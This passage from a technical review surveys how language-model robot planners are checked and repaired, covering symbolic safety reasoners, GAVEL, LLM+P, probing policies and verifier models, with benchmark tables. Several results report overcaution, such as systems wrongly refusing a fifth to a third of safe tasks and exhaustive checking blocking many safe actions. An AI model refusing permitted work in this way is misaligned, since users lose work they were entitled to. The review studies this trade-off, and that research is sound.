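*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by adding a reasoner, a program that derives what follows from a set of facts and definitions. The paper defines unsafe states by general properties, such as a running microwave with a metal object inside. If the scene description lists foil as metal, the reasoner can classify the plan as unsafe without a special rule for foil, and the same definition covers forks and pots.

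The reasoner returns one of three verdicts. If a plan is safe, the robot may execute it. If it is unsafe, the language model receives an explanation of what causes the danger, for example that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, which could cause sparks. If the reasoner lacks a fact, the verdict is unknown and the system asks the user. Wu and colleagues chose this design because classical planning languages treat every unlisted fact as false. If the robot's camera has not identified the wrapping, a system using such a language would conclude that the wrapping isn't metal.

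The definitions a symbolic model needs can be drawn from existing documents. Wu and colleagues had a language model draft rules from about 40 safety documents and cite the sentences it relied on. Three experts checked the drafts and approved 92 rules in two days. In industry, MaCoPlanner turns manuals into constraints on the order of actions and the changes of state they cause, according to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026).

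Wu and colleagues tested their system on SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks of which some are inherently unsafe. They compared several ways of using the same safety knowledge:

| Method | Hazardous plans | Goals reached | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with step-by-step reasoning | 9.8% | 59.1% | 14.4% |
| The same, with the safety rules in the prompt | 1.2% | 67.0% | 22.7% |
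| Reasoner that only rejects | 0.0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| Reasoner that explains | 0.0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

Both versions of the reasoner eliminated hazardous plans, but the explanations let the model finish more tasks. Without them, it often gave up on tasks that had a safe solution. The full system needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average and still refused a fifth of the safe tasks.

The result of zero hazardous plans depends on the facts and rules given to the reasoner. In this test, it used scene descriptions that a person had corrected, while Wu and colleagues' own image pipeline was 76.3% accurate. The share of hazardous plans was 11.0% with only the rules drafted from documents, 1.0% with only the hand-written rules, and zero with both.

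### Repairing the plan without the language model

SayPlan, VeriGraph and the reasoner return every error to the language model, even when the fix is obvious. If a plan has the robot grasp a potato from across the room, the missing step, driving to the potato, follows directly from the violated precondition. Wang and colleagues' GAVEL makes such corrections itself and calls the model again only for errors that the rules cannot resolve.

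GAVEL's edits follow directly from the rules. If the robot is too far from an object, GAVEL adds a step to drive to it. If the object is in a closed container, GAVEL adds steps to drive to the container and open it. If the plan leaves a container open or a dangerous appliance on, GAVEL adds a step to close it or switch it off.

One edit can expose another fault, so the repair runs in a loop:

1. Roll out the plan and list any violated precondition, unmet goal conditions and safety violations.
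2. Compare the plan with the best one so far and keep the better of the two. A plan that can run beats one that cannot. Ties go to the plan that reaches the goal, then to the safe plan, and then to the one with the lower execution cost.
3. If the plan has no faults, return it.
4. If the rules do not determine an edit for any of the faults, stop.
5. Make the edit.
6. If the edited plan has already come up, stop, because the repair is going in circles.
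7. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the edited plan.

If faults remain when the loop stops, GAVEL sends a structured description of them to the language model, which writes a new plan. The limit, for instance five, applies only to calls to the model, so GAVEL can make any number of edits between calls.

Suppose the model's potato plan begins with NavigateTo(potato) and Grasp(potato). The first action is invalid because the potato is inside the closed fridge, so GAVEL inserts NavigateTo(fridge) and Open(fridge), and the rollout continues. The fridge is still open at the end of the plan, so GAVEL adds the actions to close it. The full gripper at the microwave is harder to fix, because the precondition requires a free gripper but doesn't determine where the potato should go in the meantime. Wang and colleagues do not mention an edit for this case, so the error would probably go back to the language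 model, which can suggest putting the potato on the counter.

*SAGE* (2026) takes a middle course between making a small edit and writing a completely new plan. It divides a task into subgoals and repairs only the one that failed. Its checker tracks only where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. The rest of the plan stays the same, so the model has fewer chances to spoil steps that were already correct.

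### Feedback and repair compared

Wang and colleagues tested feedback and repair separately on 100 long household tasks in ten simulated scenes from BEHAVIOR-1K. The tasks involve fetching objects, opening containers, operating appliances and delivering things. The reference plans take 8 to 17 actions, 12.2 on average, and they confirmed in advance that every plan works. All methods started from the same graph and had the same limit on model calls. The feedback method reproduces SayPlan's loop, while the repair method gets one plan from the model and then relies on edits alone. The table gives averages over five runs with two small models that can run locally.

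| Model | Method | Success | Model calls per task | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Model alone | 21.8% | 1.0 | 9.2 s |
| | Feedback only | 55.4% | 3.4 | 27.6 s |
| | Repair only | 67.7% | 1.0 | 9.2 s |
| | Repair, then feedback | 88.8% | 1.7 | 15.0 s |
| Qwen3-8B | Model alone | 41.2% | 1.0 | 13.3 s |
| | Feedback only | 76.4% | 2.7 | 24.6 s |
| | Repair only | 76.2% | 1.0 | 13.5 s |
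| | Repair, then feedback | 91.8% | 1.5 | 15.5 s |

Repair did as well as feedback with the larger model and needed no further calls. It did better than feedback with the smaller model, presumably because a weak model often fails to correct an error even when the error is described to it. Combining the two beat either method alone by at least 15 percentage points, so they must correct partly different errors. The combination was also faster than feedback alone, because the model had fewer errors left to correct.

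The advantage also held for longer instructions. Wang and colleagues wrote 500 instructions that each combine two to five independent tasks, with an average of 18.8 actions across almost five rooms. A single bad plan makes the whole instruction fail. Qwen3-8B completed 19.9% of the instructions alone, 75.6% with feedback and 92.6% with GAVEL. Planning took 31.8 seconds alone, 51.4 with feedback and 39.3 with GAVEL.

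They then took every fifth instruction and compared the small models with two hosted ones, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic:

| Model | Success alone | Success with GAVEL | Planning time alone | Planning time with GAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.4% | 75.2% | 23.0 s | 35.0 s |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 89.2% | 31.8 s | 39.3 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.6% | 99.2% | 16.5 s | 16.5 s |
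| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.6% | 99.4% | 18.0 s | 18.2 s |

On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than Qwen3-8B, which is surprising given how well recent frontier models do on competition planning tasks in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. GAVEL raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success by almost 75 percentage points without adding measurable planning time, so it can hardly have called the model again. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from automatic edits, such as adding a missing drive action or closing a door. The model's plans were probably close to correct, but one forgotten door is enough to fail an instruction with 19 actions.

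Wang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that better models do not replace explicit checking. The results support this for a model that gets one attempt and no feedback. But the comparison doesn't include hosted models that get feedback but no repair. A strong model told that "the fridge is still open" would very likely add the missing step, and might also get close to 99%. The evidence that repair beats feedback therefore comes only from the two small models. For stronger models, the clearest benefit of repair is that it saves calls.

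### What the success rates measure

Wang and colleagues tested these plans in a simulation rather than on a robot. They wrote a simplified two-dimensional version of BEHAVIOR-1K that keeps the floor plans, object properties and navigation distances, and carries out the same nine types of action. Its rules closely resemble those of GAVEL's checker, so a plan that passes the checker will usually pass the test too, unless GAVEL started from the wrong objects or the wrong goal. Most of the remaining failures came from misreading the instruction before planning began.

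This overlap would be a serious problem if both programs shared the same mistake, for example if both allowed the robot to open a microwave that BEHAVIOR-1K keeps locked. To test for this, Wang and colleagues ran all 100 single tasks in OmniGibson, the full three-dimensional simulator behind the benchmark. The two programs agreed about success on every task. A plan takes about 17 minutes to run in OmniGibson and one second in the simplified version. The shortcut is understandable, since the study's 5,500 evaluations would have taken about 65 days in OmniGibson if run one after another.

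The agreement is good evidence that the simplified rules match the simulator's logic on tasks of this kind. If the graph is correct, a plan that GAVEL approves puts its actions in a possible order, reaches the stated goal and leaves the doors closed. This check is useful because errors of these kinds made most of the unaided plans fail.

But the experiment does not show that a robot could carry out the movements. Wang and colleagues evaluated plans at the level of symbolic actions, where "Grasp" is a single step. The graph does not capture whether the arm can reach the back of the fridge or whether the potato slips, and they name geometric feasibility as a gap. In SayCan's drawer tasks, the robot failed to carry out most of its correct plans.

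### Leaving the planning to a planner

A classical planner uses the same information as a rollout check and can search for a valid plan itself, which raises the question of why the language model should write the plan.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) limits the language model to translation. A person writes the action rules once in PDDL, a formal planning language. The language model translates each request into a second PDDL file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A classical planner then finds the plan, and the language model translates it back into ordinary language. If the planner is sound, its plan cannot violate the rules in the files.

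Unlike a rollout, which only rejects bad plans, the planner can also find a good one. In a demonstration, a robot with one gripper had to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away a soup can that was on the way. GPT-4 alone had the robot take the bottle to the pantry and then go back for the can. The planner had the robot take the bottle along, put it down to throw away the can, and pick it up again. Both plans would have passed a rollout check, but the planner's had a cost of 22, compared with 31 for GPT-4's.

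Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on seven planning domains, each with 20 tasks. With the planner, the system solved all the tasks about mixing cocktails and moving objects with two grippers, and between 85% and 90% of those about stacking blocks, storing crates and changing tyres. GPT-4 alone, with one worked example, solved at most half of the tasks in any domain. But the system solved only 20% of the tasks about building towers and none of those about painting floor tiles. Most failures came from errors in the translated file. For the floor tiles, GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected, so the planner could not plan moves between them. When GPT-4 did not have an example of a correct file, the system solved no tasks.

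Translation errors of this kind are easy to notice because the planner finds no plan. Others are harder to detect. If the model writes that the potato is on the counter when it is in the fridge, the planner will find a plan that is correct for the file but not for the actual kitchen. A rollout check has the same weakness. One remedy is to test the file against the scene during execution. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the robot uses a vision model to check each precondition before it acts. If one is false, the robot corrects its scene graph and the classical planner makes a new plan.

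Wang and colleagues compared GAVEL with another method, based on EPoG, that plans without a language model. *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes EPoG, a system for moving objects around a house. EPoG compares the current graph with a graph of the goal and turns each difference into an action. Removing a link between two objects means picking one up, adding a link means putting it down, and changing a door's state means opening or closing it. EPoG then orders these actions to respect their dependencies and keep the route short. It uses a language model only to guess where objects are and to handle problems during execution. In the paper's own tests, which covered five kinds of transport task in 46 simulated homes, EPoG succeeded in 91.3% of cases.

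In the multi-task test by Wang and colleagues, their version of this method completed 60.2% of the 500 instructions. It planned faster than any other method, in 13.9 seconds, but failed on all 199 instructions that required an appliance to change an object. It completed all the others. For example, suppose the current graph has a raw potato in the fridge and the goal graph has a cooked potato on the table. The planner can turn the difference in location into actions, such as opening the fridge, picking up the potato and putting it on the table. But none of its four edits corresponds to the change from raw to cooked, so the potato stays raw. A language model, by contrast, can draw on general knowledge that people cook potatoes in microwaves and wash plates in dishwashers.

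Wang and colleagues conclude that the language model should remain the main planner, but their result supports this only in comparison with a planner that lacks the relevant actions. GAVEL's rules already specify that running certain appliances makes objects cooked, washed or dried. A classical planner with the same nine actions and effects could in principle search for a plan that includes the microwave, but Wang and colleagues did not test such a planner. The language model would still have to turn "heat the potato" into a formal goal, a task GPT-4 often got wrong in LLM+P.

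## Choosing which assumptions to check, and keeping facts apart from guesses

Rollouts and classical planners start from a list of facts about the scene. When a fact is missing, the robot can probe for it, which is fairly reliable but takes time and may change the scene. Alternatively, a model can predict the fact from what the robot already knows, which takes almost no time but can be wrong. A robot that probes everything may run out of time before finishing its task, so it has to choose which assumptions to probe. It also has to keep track of which entries in its record are only predictions.

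### When a check pays

The following formula is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the systems below:

value of a check = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·R − c

Here p is the probability that the assumption is false, d is the share of false assumptions that the check detects, and L is the loss from acting on a false one. The check also rejects a share f of true assumptions, and each of these false alarms causes a loss R through needless replanning. Running the check itself causes a loss c. The check is worth making if its value is positive.

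Suppose the potato robot is 90% sure that the microwave is empty, and running it with a forgotten metal bowl inside would cause damage. With p = 0.1, d = 0.9, L = 100, f = 0.05, R = 10 and c = 1, the value of checking is 9 − 0.45 − 1 = 7.55, so the robot should look. If the forgotten object could only be a plate, which would mean a short detour, L might be 5. The value would then be −1, and the robot should go ahead without looking. With the other numbers unchanged, checking is worthwhile when L is above about 16.

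The formula assumes that the robot will do something else if the check fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the GAVEL group) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that information has no value if it can't change the action. If the robot will run the microwave whatever it sees, looking inside first takes extra effort without changing the average loss. A system that scores checks by how much they reduce the risk of a fixed action will therefore never rate a check as worth making.

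Their paper concerns software agents that act on stored memories, such as a shipping address recorded sixty days ago. The agent can use that address unchecked for printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. The agent may also refuse to act, which makes three decisions possible. Suppose the assumption is false with probability 0.1, the check is right 90% of the time and costs 1, and refusing costs 10. Their result then gives these ranges:

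| Loss if the assumption is false | Best decision |
|---|---|
| Below about 31 | Act without checking |
| From 31 to 720 | Check, and act only if the check passes |
| Above 720 | Refuse without checking |

The lower threshold is above 16 because this check raises more false alarms and every refusal costs 10, even a justified one. The last row appears because the assumption still has a 1.2% probability of being false after a passed check, and at very high stakes this remaining risk makes the check a waste of money. A perfect check that cost less than 9 would remove that row.

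Two checks can also be useful together when neither is useful alone. Suppose the robot should start only if it is nearly certain that the potato is in the fridge and that the microwave is empty. Confirming one leaves the other in doubt, so a robot that evaluates each check separately will make neither. Wang, Wang and colleagues built a system, AMV-Guard, that looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile. In one configuration on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of software tools, the agent carried out 100% of the safe actions with this lookahead, up from 17.0% without it.

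In tests of AMV-Guard on AppWorld, an agent that made no checks completed 35.5% of the tasks, and 19.5% of its runs included a harmful action. Checking everything reduced harmful runs to 8.5%, but it also reduced task completion to 11.0%, because the checks stopped almost half of the safe actions. AMV-Guard completed 28.0% of the tasks with harm in 10.0% of the runs, so it achieved most of the reduction in harm while giving up some success. A fixed policy with the same information completed slightly more tasks (30.5%) but used more resources for checking.

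The same reasoning applies to other sources of information. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a language model decides whether to answer a question from memory or look it up first. It should look it up if the chance of a correct answer afterwards, multiplied by a discount factor for the delay, is at least the chance of being right from memory. With 90% accuracy after a lookup and a discount factor of 0.8, the model should answer from memory only if it is more than 72% likely to be right. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to asking the user a question, weighing the benefit of asking against the user's effort.

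### Active Epistemic Control

Active Epistemic Control is the full procedure behind Qu's two stores, one for grounded facts and one for beliefs. A language model first writes several candidate plans. Each comes with a list of preconditions and the value, true or false, that the plan expects for each of them. The system then works through the open questions:

1. Pick a precondition that neither store covers.
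2. Get a prediction from a model that sees only the grounded facts. It returns μ, the estimated probability that the precondition is true, and σ, a measure of how uncertain that estimate is.
3. If μ is close to 0.5 or σ is above a limit, probe. Save the answer as a grounded fact, together with anything else the probe has revealed, and drop every plan that expected a different answer.
4. Otherwise, save the prediction as a belief, and drop every plan that expected a different value.
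5. Repeat until no precondition is open, the probes run out or no plan is left.
6. Test the best remaining plan against the grounded facts alone. Approve it if it passes, and report failure if it doesn't.

The two numbers in step 2, the average and σ, measure different kinds of doubt. Qu obtains them from an ensemble, a set of predictions for the same question. An average near 0.5 favours neither answer. σ measures how widely the predictions differ, and it can be high even when the average clearly favours one answer, such as at 0.9. The model receives only grounded facts so that it cannot use one guess as evidence for the next.

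Suppose the robot has three plans for the potato. Plan A is to take it from the fridge, assuming the microwave is empty. Plan B is also to take it from the fridge, but first to remove a plate from the microwave. Plan C is to take it from the counter. The model gives a probability of 0.55 that the potato is in the fridge, so the robot opens the fridge, sees the potato and drops plan C. The model gives a probability of 0.95, with little uncertainty, that the microwave is empty, so the system saves this as a belief and drops plan B.

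If the microwave does contain a plate, the robot has dropped the plan it needed. That is inefficient, but it does not make the robot commit to plan A, because the final test requires each precondition to be a grounded fact or to follow from grounded facts, and "the microwave is empty" is only a belief. A second part of the test, which Qu formulates in category theory, checks that the actions fit together and reach the goal.

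The published procedure has a gap. Step 1 skips every precondition that already has a belief, so the robot does not check inside the microwave. The final test must then reject plan A even if the microwave is empty, unless another probe happens to reveal what is inside or a rule derives it from known facts. One fix would be to probe the beliefs behind the best remaining plan just before the final test. Predictions would still save work, because the robot would not probe anything that only the dropped plans needed.

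A robot with a camera also needs a way to tell "false" from "not visible". The prompts in *Seeing is Believing* (2025), written for the four-legged robot Spot, allow a vision-language model to answer only yes or no. Some questions ask whether a statement is known to be true, and others ask whether it is known to be false. The model has to answer no when the evidence is insufficient. If it answers no to both questions about a statement, the robot can treat the statement as unknown.

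### What the guarantee depends on

Qu proves a lower bound on the probability that an approved plan is feasible:

P(plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(p)

The sum covers every fact p that the system has grounded since the start, and ε(p) is an upper bound on the probability that p's recorded value is wrong. If all the grounded facts are correct and the checker is sound, the plan is feasible. The chance that at least one fact is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. Wrong beliefs do not enter the sum, because the final test never uses them.

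Eight probes, each with a 2% error rate, guarantee at least an 84% chance that all the answers are correct. Fifty give no guarantee, because their error rates add up to 100%. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 85% for eight probes and 36% for fifty, so the bound is close for a few facts and very pessimistic for many. The sum also counts facts that the robot learned by accident. A robot that opens the fridge for the potato and also records the eggs and the butter adds three possible errors.

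Frequent checks help only if the answers are accurate enough, and an error rate of 2% is optimistic for checks made with a camera. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models yes-or-no questions about simulated household scenes. Even the strongest models were less than 90% accurate on whether something was open, reachable or next to something else. At an error rate of 10%, no guarantee remains after ten facts, and a single run in their benchmark can require up to 120 answers. A classical planner that relied on these answers solved only 5% of the household tasks, while the same models solved 34% by choosing actions directly. In tasks with blocks on a table, where the models judged most relations almost perfectly, the planner solved 46% and the models choosing actions directly solved 9%.

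The guarantee also depends on four assumptions:

- **The checker is sound.** Qu assumes this in the proof, but the software can disable an inference rule that has repeatedly led to wrong conclusions. In practice, then, some rules may be wrong until a failure exposes them.
- **The initial facts are correct.** They count as certain and add nothing to the sum. This is reasonable in ALFWorld, where a simulator describes the room in text. If they came from a camera, their error rates would belong in the sum too.
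- **Facts stay true until the robot acts on them.** Facts can go stale, and sometimes the robot's own probe is the cause. Opening the fridge, for example, ends the truth of "the fridge is closed". The update rule as published only adds facts, so an implementation has to overwrite the old one.
- **The error rates apply to the probes the robot actually makes.** This is the hardest assumption to meet, because the system chooses its probes as it goes.

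The system probes facts when its predictions about them are uncertain. These facts are often hard to see, so the error rate for them may be higher than the one measured on typical scenes. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model judged facts with 98.5% accuracy for a real two-armed Kuka robot and 86.7% for a real Franka arm. For the Franka, it was always right about four of the six types of fact but only 60% accurate on the other two, so the average greatly understates the risk of a plan that depends on either of those two.

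Approval also selects for errors. Suppose there is no potato in the house, and the robot looks in ten places with a 2% chance each time of mistaking something else for one. In about 18% of runs, it makes this mistake and approves a plan, and every plan it approves fails. The ten chances of error add up to 20%, so the bound holds across all runs, including those that end without a plan. It does not hold for the approved plans alone, which are the ones a user cares about.

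Repeating a question can lower the error rate, but by less when the answers tend to be wrong together. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* puts each question to a vision-language model in five different wordings and takes the majority answer. If each answer were wrong 10% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But all five answers come from the same model and the same image. If the question is about a potato hidden behind a milk carton, the model may give the same wrong answer five times. When the answers agree, the system therefore also asks the model whether the view is good enough, and looks for a better viewpoint if it isn't.

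### How much the results can bear

On the 134 ALFWorld test tasks, Qu reports an average success rate of 98.7%, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, the best earlier agent in the comparison. The difference is equivalent to about half a task. Both figures are unweighted averages over six task types, so a type with few tasks counts as much as one with many.

There are other reasons to read little into the lead. Active Epistemic Control uses a model from WALL-E to make its predictions, so it partly builds on the method it is compared with. It also needs several rounds of learning from failed episodes, solving 88% of the tasks in the initial round and about 98% after three or four more. In runs by Oh and colleagues, plain ReAct did just as well on ALFWorld with a newer language model.

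ScienceWorld leaves more room for improvement. With the small model Llama-3-8B, the system scored 61.4 on familiar tasks and 58.6 on unfamiliar ones. WKM, an agent that predicts missing facts without verifying them, scored 60.1 and 54.8. The system's lead is small, but it is larger on unfamiliar tasks (3.8 points) than on familiar ones (1.3 points). Predictions are probably less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, so we would expect this pattern if grounding facts helps.

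The most informative experiments removed parts of the system. Removing the final test on grounded facts raised the failure rate on ALFWorld from 2% to 9%, or by about nine tasks, and doubled the number of replanning rounds from three to six. Removing the rule that decides between probing and predicting raised the failure rate to 4% and the number of rounds to five. These results support the final test more strongly than the rule.

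The paper's title refers to query efficiency, but Qu does not report how many queries the system made. The paper describes a variant that probes every missing fact, which would be the natural comparison, but the result tables omit it. It is therefore unclear whether the predictions save many probes. Without the query counts, readers also cannot work out what the guarantee would have been in a typical run.

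### Probing on a budget

Song and Cai limit the number of probes in advance. Their system, EnvProbe, may spend at most a quarter of the available steps on them. Before each action, it scores every fact in the agent's record:

score = criticality + dependency + staleness + uncertainty

Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1. Criticality is the fact's importance to the task, and dependency is highest if the next action relies directly on the fact. Staleness grows with the agent's estimate of how long the fact has gone unchecked, and uncertainty is one minus the agent's stated confidence. The agent probes the highest-scoring fact if its score is at least 1.5 and the budget allows it. Otherwise, the agent carries out the next action.

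At the microwave, the assumption "the gripper is free" might score 0.8 for criticality and 1 for dependency. The total of 1.8 triggers a probe even if the agent reports zero uncertainty. If the gripper is actually holding something, a system that checked only uncertain assumptions would miss the error.

Song and Cai measured how much of the agent's record was correct at the end of a run. In ToolDAGWorld, a simulated workflow in which software tools depend on one another, the full score did better than probing at regular intervals, but leaving out uncertainty did better still:

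| Rule for choosing probes | Facts correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Probes at regular intervals | 31.3% |
| Full score | 43.1% |
| Without criticality | 27.1% |
| Without dependency | 31.0% |
| Without staleness | 40.5% |
| Without uncertainty | 48.8% |
| Criticality and dependency only | 49.1% |

The structure of the task was a better guide to what to check than the agent's reports about itself, because agents are often confident about facts they have wrong. But a more accurate record did not lead to more finished tasks. Without the uncertainty term, task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute this to the steps the probes used. The corrected potato plan, for example, takes 22 actions. EnvProbe could spend seven of the 28 available steps on probes, leaving 21, one too few.

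The evidence that the probes themselves helped is weaker than it appears from the table. In ToolDAGWorld, none of EnvProbe's probes were recorded as correcting a wrong fact. Song and Cai attribute this to limitations of the scoring software, but the improvement there remains unexplained. In two worlds about locations and routes, 34.1% of the facts were correct with EnvProbe and 30.3% with regular probes. Another comparison lists 38.7% for an agent that never probed. These figures seem to come from different sets of runs, because one of the other policies appears with two different values. They therefore don't prove that probing did harm, but they also provide no evidence that it was better than not probing in those worlds.

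These tests also favoured probing, because every probe took one step, returned the true value and left the world unchanged. Wang, Wang and colleagues adapted EnvProbe to ToolSandbox, where checks can be wrong. It used slightly more resources than a policy of checking everything and still allowed harmful actions in 49.0% of cases, compared with 66.7% for an agent that never checked. A competitor's adaptation may not show EnvProbe at its best. However, its score does not account for how serious the consequences of a particular wrong action would be, and the original system has no option to refuse. Both omissions matter when a mistake has serious consequences.

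### Planning with probabilities

A robot can also use a prediction as a probability instead of a yes or no. GAVEL, by Wang and colleagues, does this for objects whose location is unknown. A small neural network takes an object's name, such as "mug", and estimates how likely the object is to be in each type of room. GAVEL then divides the probability for each room type equally among the reachable rooms of that type.

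The most likely room was the right one in only 47% of 832 test queries, so a robot that treated that guess as a fact would be wrong more often than not. GAVEL keeps a probability for every room and uses them all to estimate how far the robot will drive. Suppose the mug is in the kitchen with probability 0.5, in the dining room with 0.3 and in the bedroom with 0.2. The robot would drive 10 metres to find it in the kitchen, 18 if it had to go on to the dining room and 40 if it had to try the bedroom as well. The expected distance is 5 + 5.4 + 8 = 18.4 metres, whereas a planner that considered only the kitchen would expect 10.

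This matters when an instruction contains several tasks, because the robot can start with the one that takes the least effort and look around on the way. If the mug isn't in the kitchen, GAVEL removes the kitchen from the list and raises the probabilities of the other two locations to 0.6 and 0.4. It updates the probabilities for every other missing object in the same way, then works out the best order for the remaining tasks. With at most five tasks, it can compare every order, which takes 17 milliseconds per instruction.

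On the 500 combined instructions, a version that assumed each object was in its most likely room drove 82.45 metres on average. Keeping the full distribution reduced this to 79.69 metres, and reordering after each task reduced it to 78.01. All three versions completed the same share of the instructions because the robot kept searching until it found the object, so the probabilities affected only how far it drove. A reference version that knew the true locations, and also used ready-made correct plans, drove 56.17 metres. Better use of uncertain predictions therefore closed about a sixth of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from not knowing where things are.

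For some unknown facts, the robot can choose a plan that works whether or not they are true. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes RoVLaP, a system that looks for such plans. A vision-language model estimates the probability that each fact is true, or gives 0.5 if the image does not contain enough evidence, and RoVLaP combines these estimates with earlier observations. It then lists the most likely states of the whole scene until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and a planner searches for one plan that works in all the listed states.

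Suppose two independent facts are true with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. The four possible states then have probabilities 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.95, RoVLaP plans for the first three. In one test task, the robot couldn't see a bowl that might have been inside a closed cabinet. RoVLaP had the robot open the cabinet first, which works whether or not the bowl is inside.

RoVLaP has a guarantee that resembles Qu's. Azran and colleagues add up the probabilities that RoVLaP assigns to the wrong value of each fact. If the total is less than the threshold, the true state is among those the plan covers. As with Qu's bound, this condition is harder to meet when there are many facts. For example, twenty facts with a probability of 0.05 each on the wrong value add up to 1, and no threshold is high enough for that total.

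Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on ViPlan's household tasks after removing the benchmark's information about hidden objects. All methods used GPT-4.1.

| Difficulty | Model chooses the actions | Planner with a single guess about the scene | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

Judging by the percentages, each level seems to have had only 9 to 15 tasks, but the differences are large and in the same direction at every level. RoVLaP called its planner about twice per task, while the single-guess system called it four to ten times. But on the hard tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid only 22.2% of the time, no more often than with a single guess. Much of its success there must have come from updating the probabilities during execution and planning again.

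## Language models as checkers: looking for support or for refutation

A symbolic checker needs a list of preconditions, and Qu's system requires one with every candidate plan. A language model can judge a plan without a complete list because it already has a lot of ordinary knowledge, for instance that a full hand cannot open a door. But nobody can prove its verdicts sound. How many mistakes it finds depends on whether it can collect evidence and whether it is told to support the plan or to refute it.

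### Checking a plan by reading it

The simplest checkers receive the instruction and the plan as text and return a corrected plan. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, first have a language model translate the instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at some point or at all times. Their example, "Heat water, add tea, serve", becomes:

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

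F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". A program checks the syntax of the formula. A language model then goes through the plan one action at a time. It uses the action, its neighbours and the terms from the formula to decide whether to keep the action, move it, remove it or insert a missing step. It makes further passes until the plan stops changing.

Grigorev and colleagues tested this on 71 household instructions from VirtualHome, a simulator of everyday activities. A very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, wrote the plans. They did not run the corrected plans but compared them with reference plans and counted the differences:

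| Plans | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Checked by Llama-3.2-1B | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| Checked by Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| Checked by Claude, without the logic step | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

Only the order errors fell by much, and their count is hard to interpret. It comes from comparing the two plans position by position and cannot exceed the length of the corrected plan, so deleting repeated steps lowers it even if the remaining steps are in no better order. The corrected plans still lacked about ten actions each.

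The logic step made almost no difference, and the tea formula suggests why. It requires three events but does not specify their order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it.

Stronger models did much better on plans that came from people. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) used 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset in which people operate a simulated household robot. One language model, the judge, receives the goal and the list of actions, comments on each action, marks the ones to remove and reports missing steps. A second model, the planner, applies the corrections, and the two repeat this for up to five rounds.

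Hariharan and colleagues labelled the errors by hand in the episodes, which contain 1,408 actions. In a single pass, OpenAI's o4-mini found 80% of the errors, and 93% of its objections were correct. DeepSeek-R1 found 68% but raised no false alarms. A program with fixed rules found 22%. Using Gemini 2.5 in both roles over several rounds gave the best balance, finding 89% of the errors with 99% of its objections correct. Three rounds were enough for 96.5% of the sequences.

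Many of these errors are visible in the text, such as switching off a microwave that was never on or picking up a remote control while cooking. But a list of actions can leave out details the judge needs. One person set a table by picking up a plate, putting it down, picking up a plate and putting it down. The judge flagged the second pick-up as a repetition, although the person was fetching a second plate. A camera image would have shown this, but the judge had neither images nor access to the simulator.

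### Training a checker on mistakes

A checker can also choose among several proposed actions. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) describes VEGAS, a system in which a small vision-language model proposes 16 actions at each step, with a written reason for each. A verifier receives the instruction, the earlier actions, the current camera image and one of the proposals, and writes a short argument that ends in yes or no. It does this five times for every proposal, and the robot carries out the one with the highest share of yes verdicts. Because VEGAS only ranks the proposals, the robot acts even if the verifier rejects all 16.

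The verifier and the model that proposes actions start as the same three-billion-parameter model but learn from different examples. Household datasets rarely contain failures, so Singhi and colleagues had a larger model, OpenAI's o3, rewrite successful runs into failed ones. In a failed run, the robot might fetch an apple instead of a banana, or try to pick up a tennis racket it has not found yet. The larger model also explained why each action was right or wrong.

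They tested the system in two simulated households, where a chosen action such as "pick up the apple" always works if it is possible:

| Test set | No verifier | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR (800 instructions) | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| EB-ALFRED (300 instructions) | 44% | 44% | 49% |

The untrained verifier did not help, even though at least one of ten proposed actions on LangR was correct in 89% of cases, as judged by o3. The trained verifier also helped a model more than 20 times its size, raising Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%.

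Without the camera image, the verifier performed almost as well: success stayed at 71% on LangR and fell only from 49% to 47.5% on EB-ALFRED. Singhi and colleagues suggest that the reasons attached to the proposals already describe the scene in words. If so, the verifier relies heavily on descriptions written by the model it is supposed to check, and may miss errors in them.

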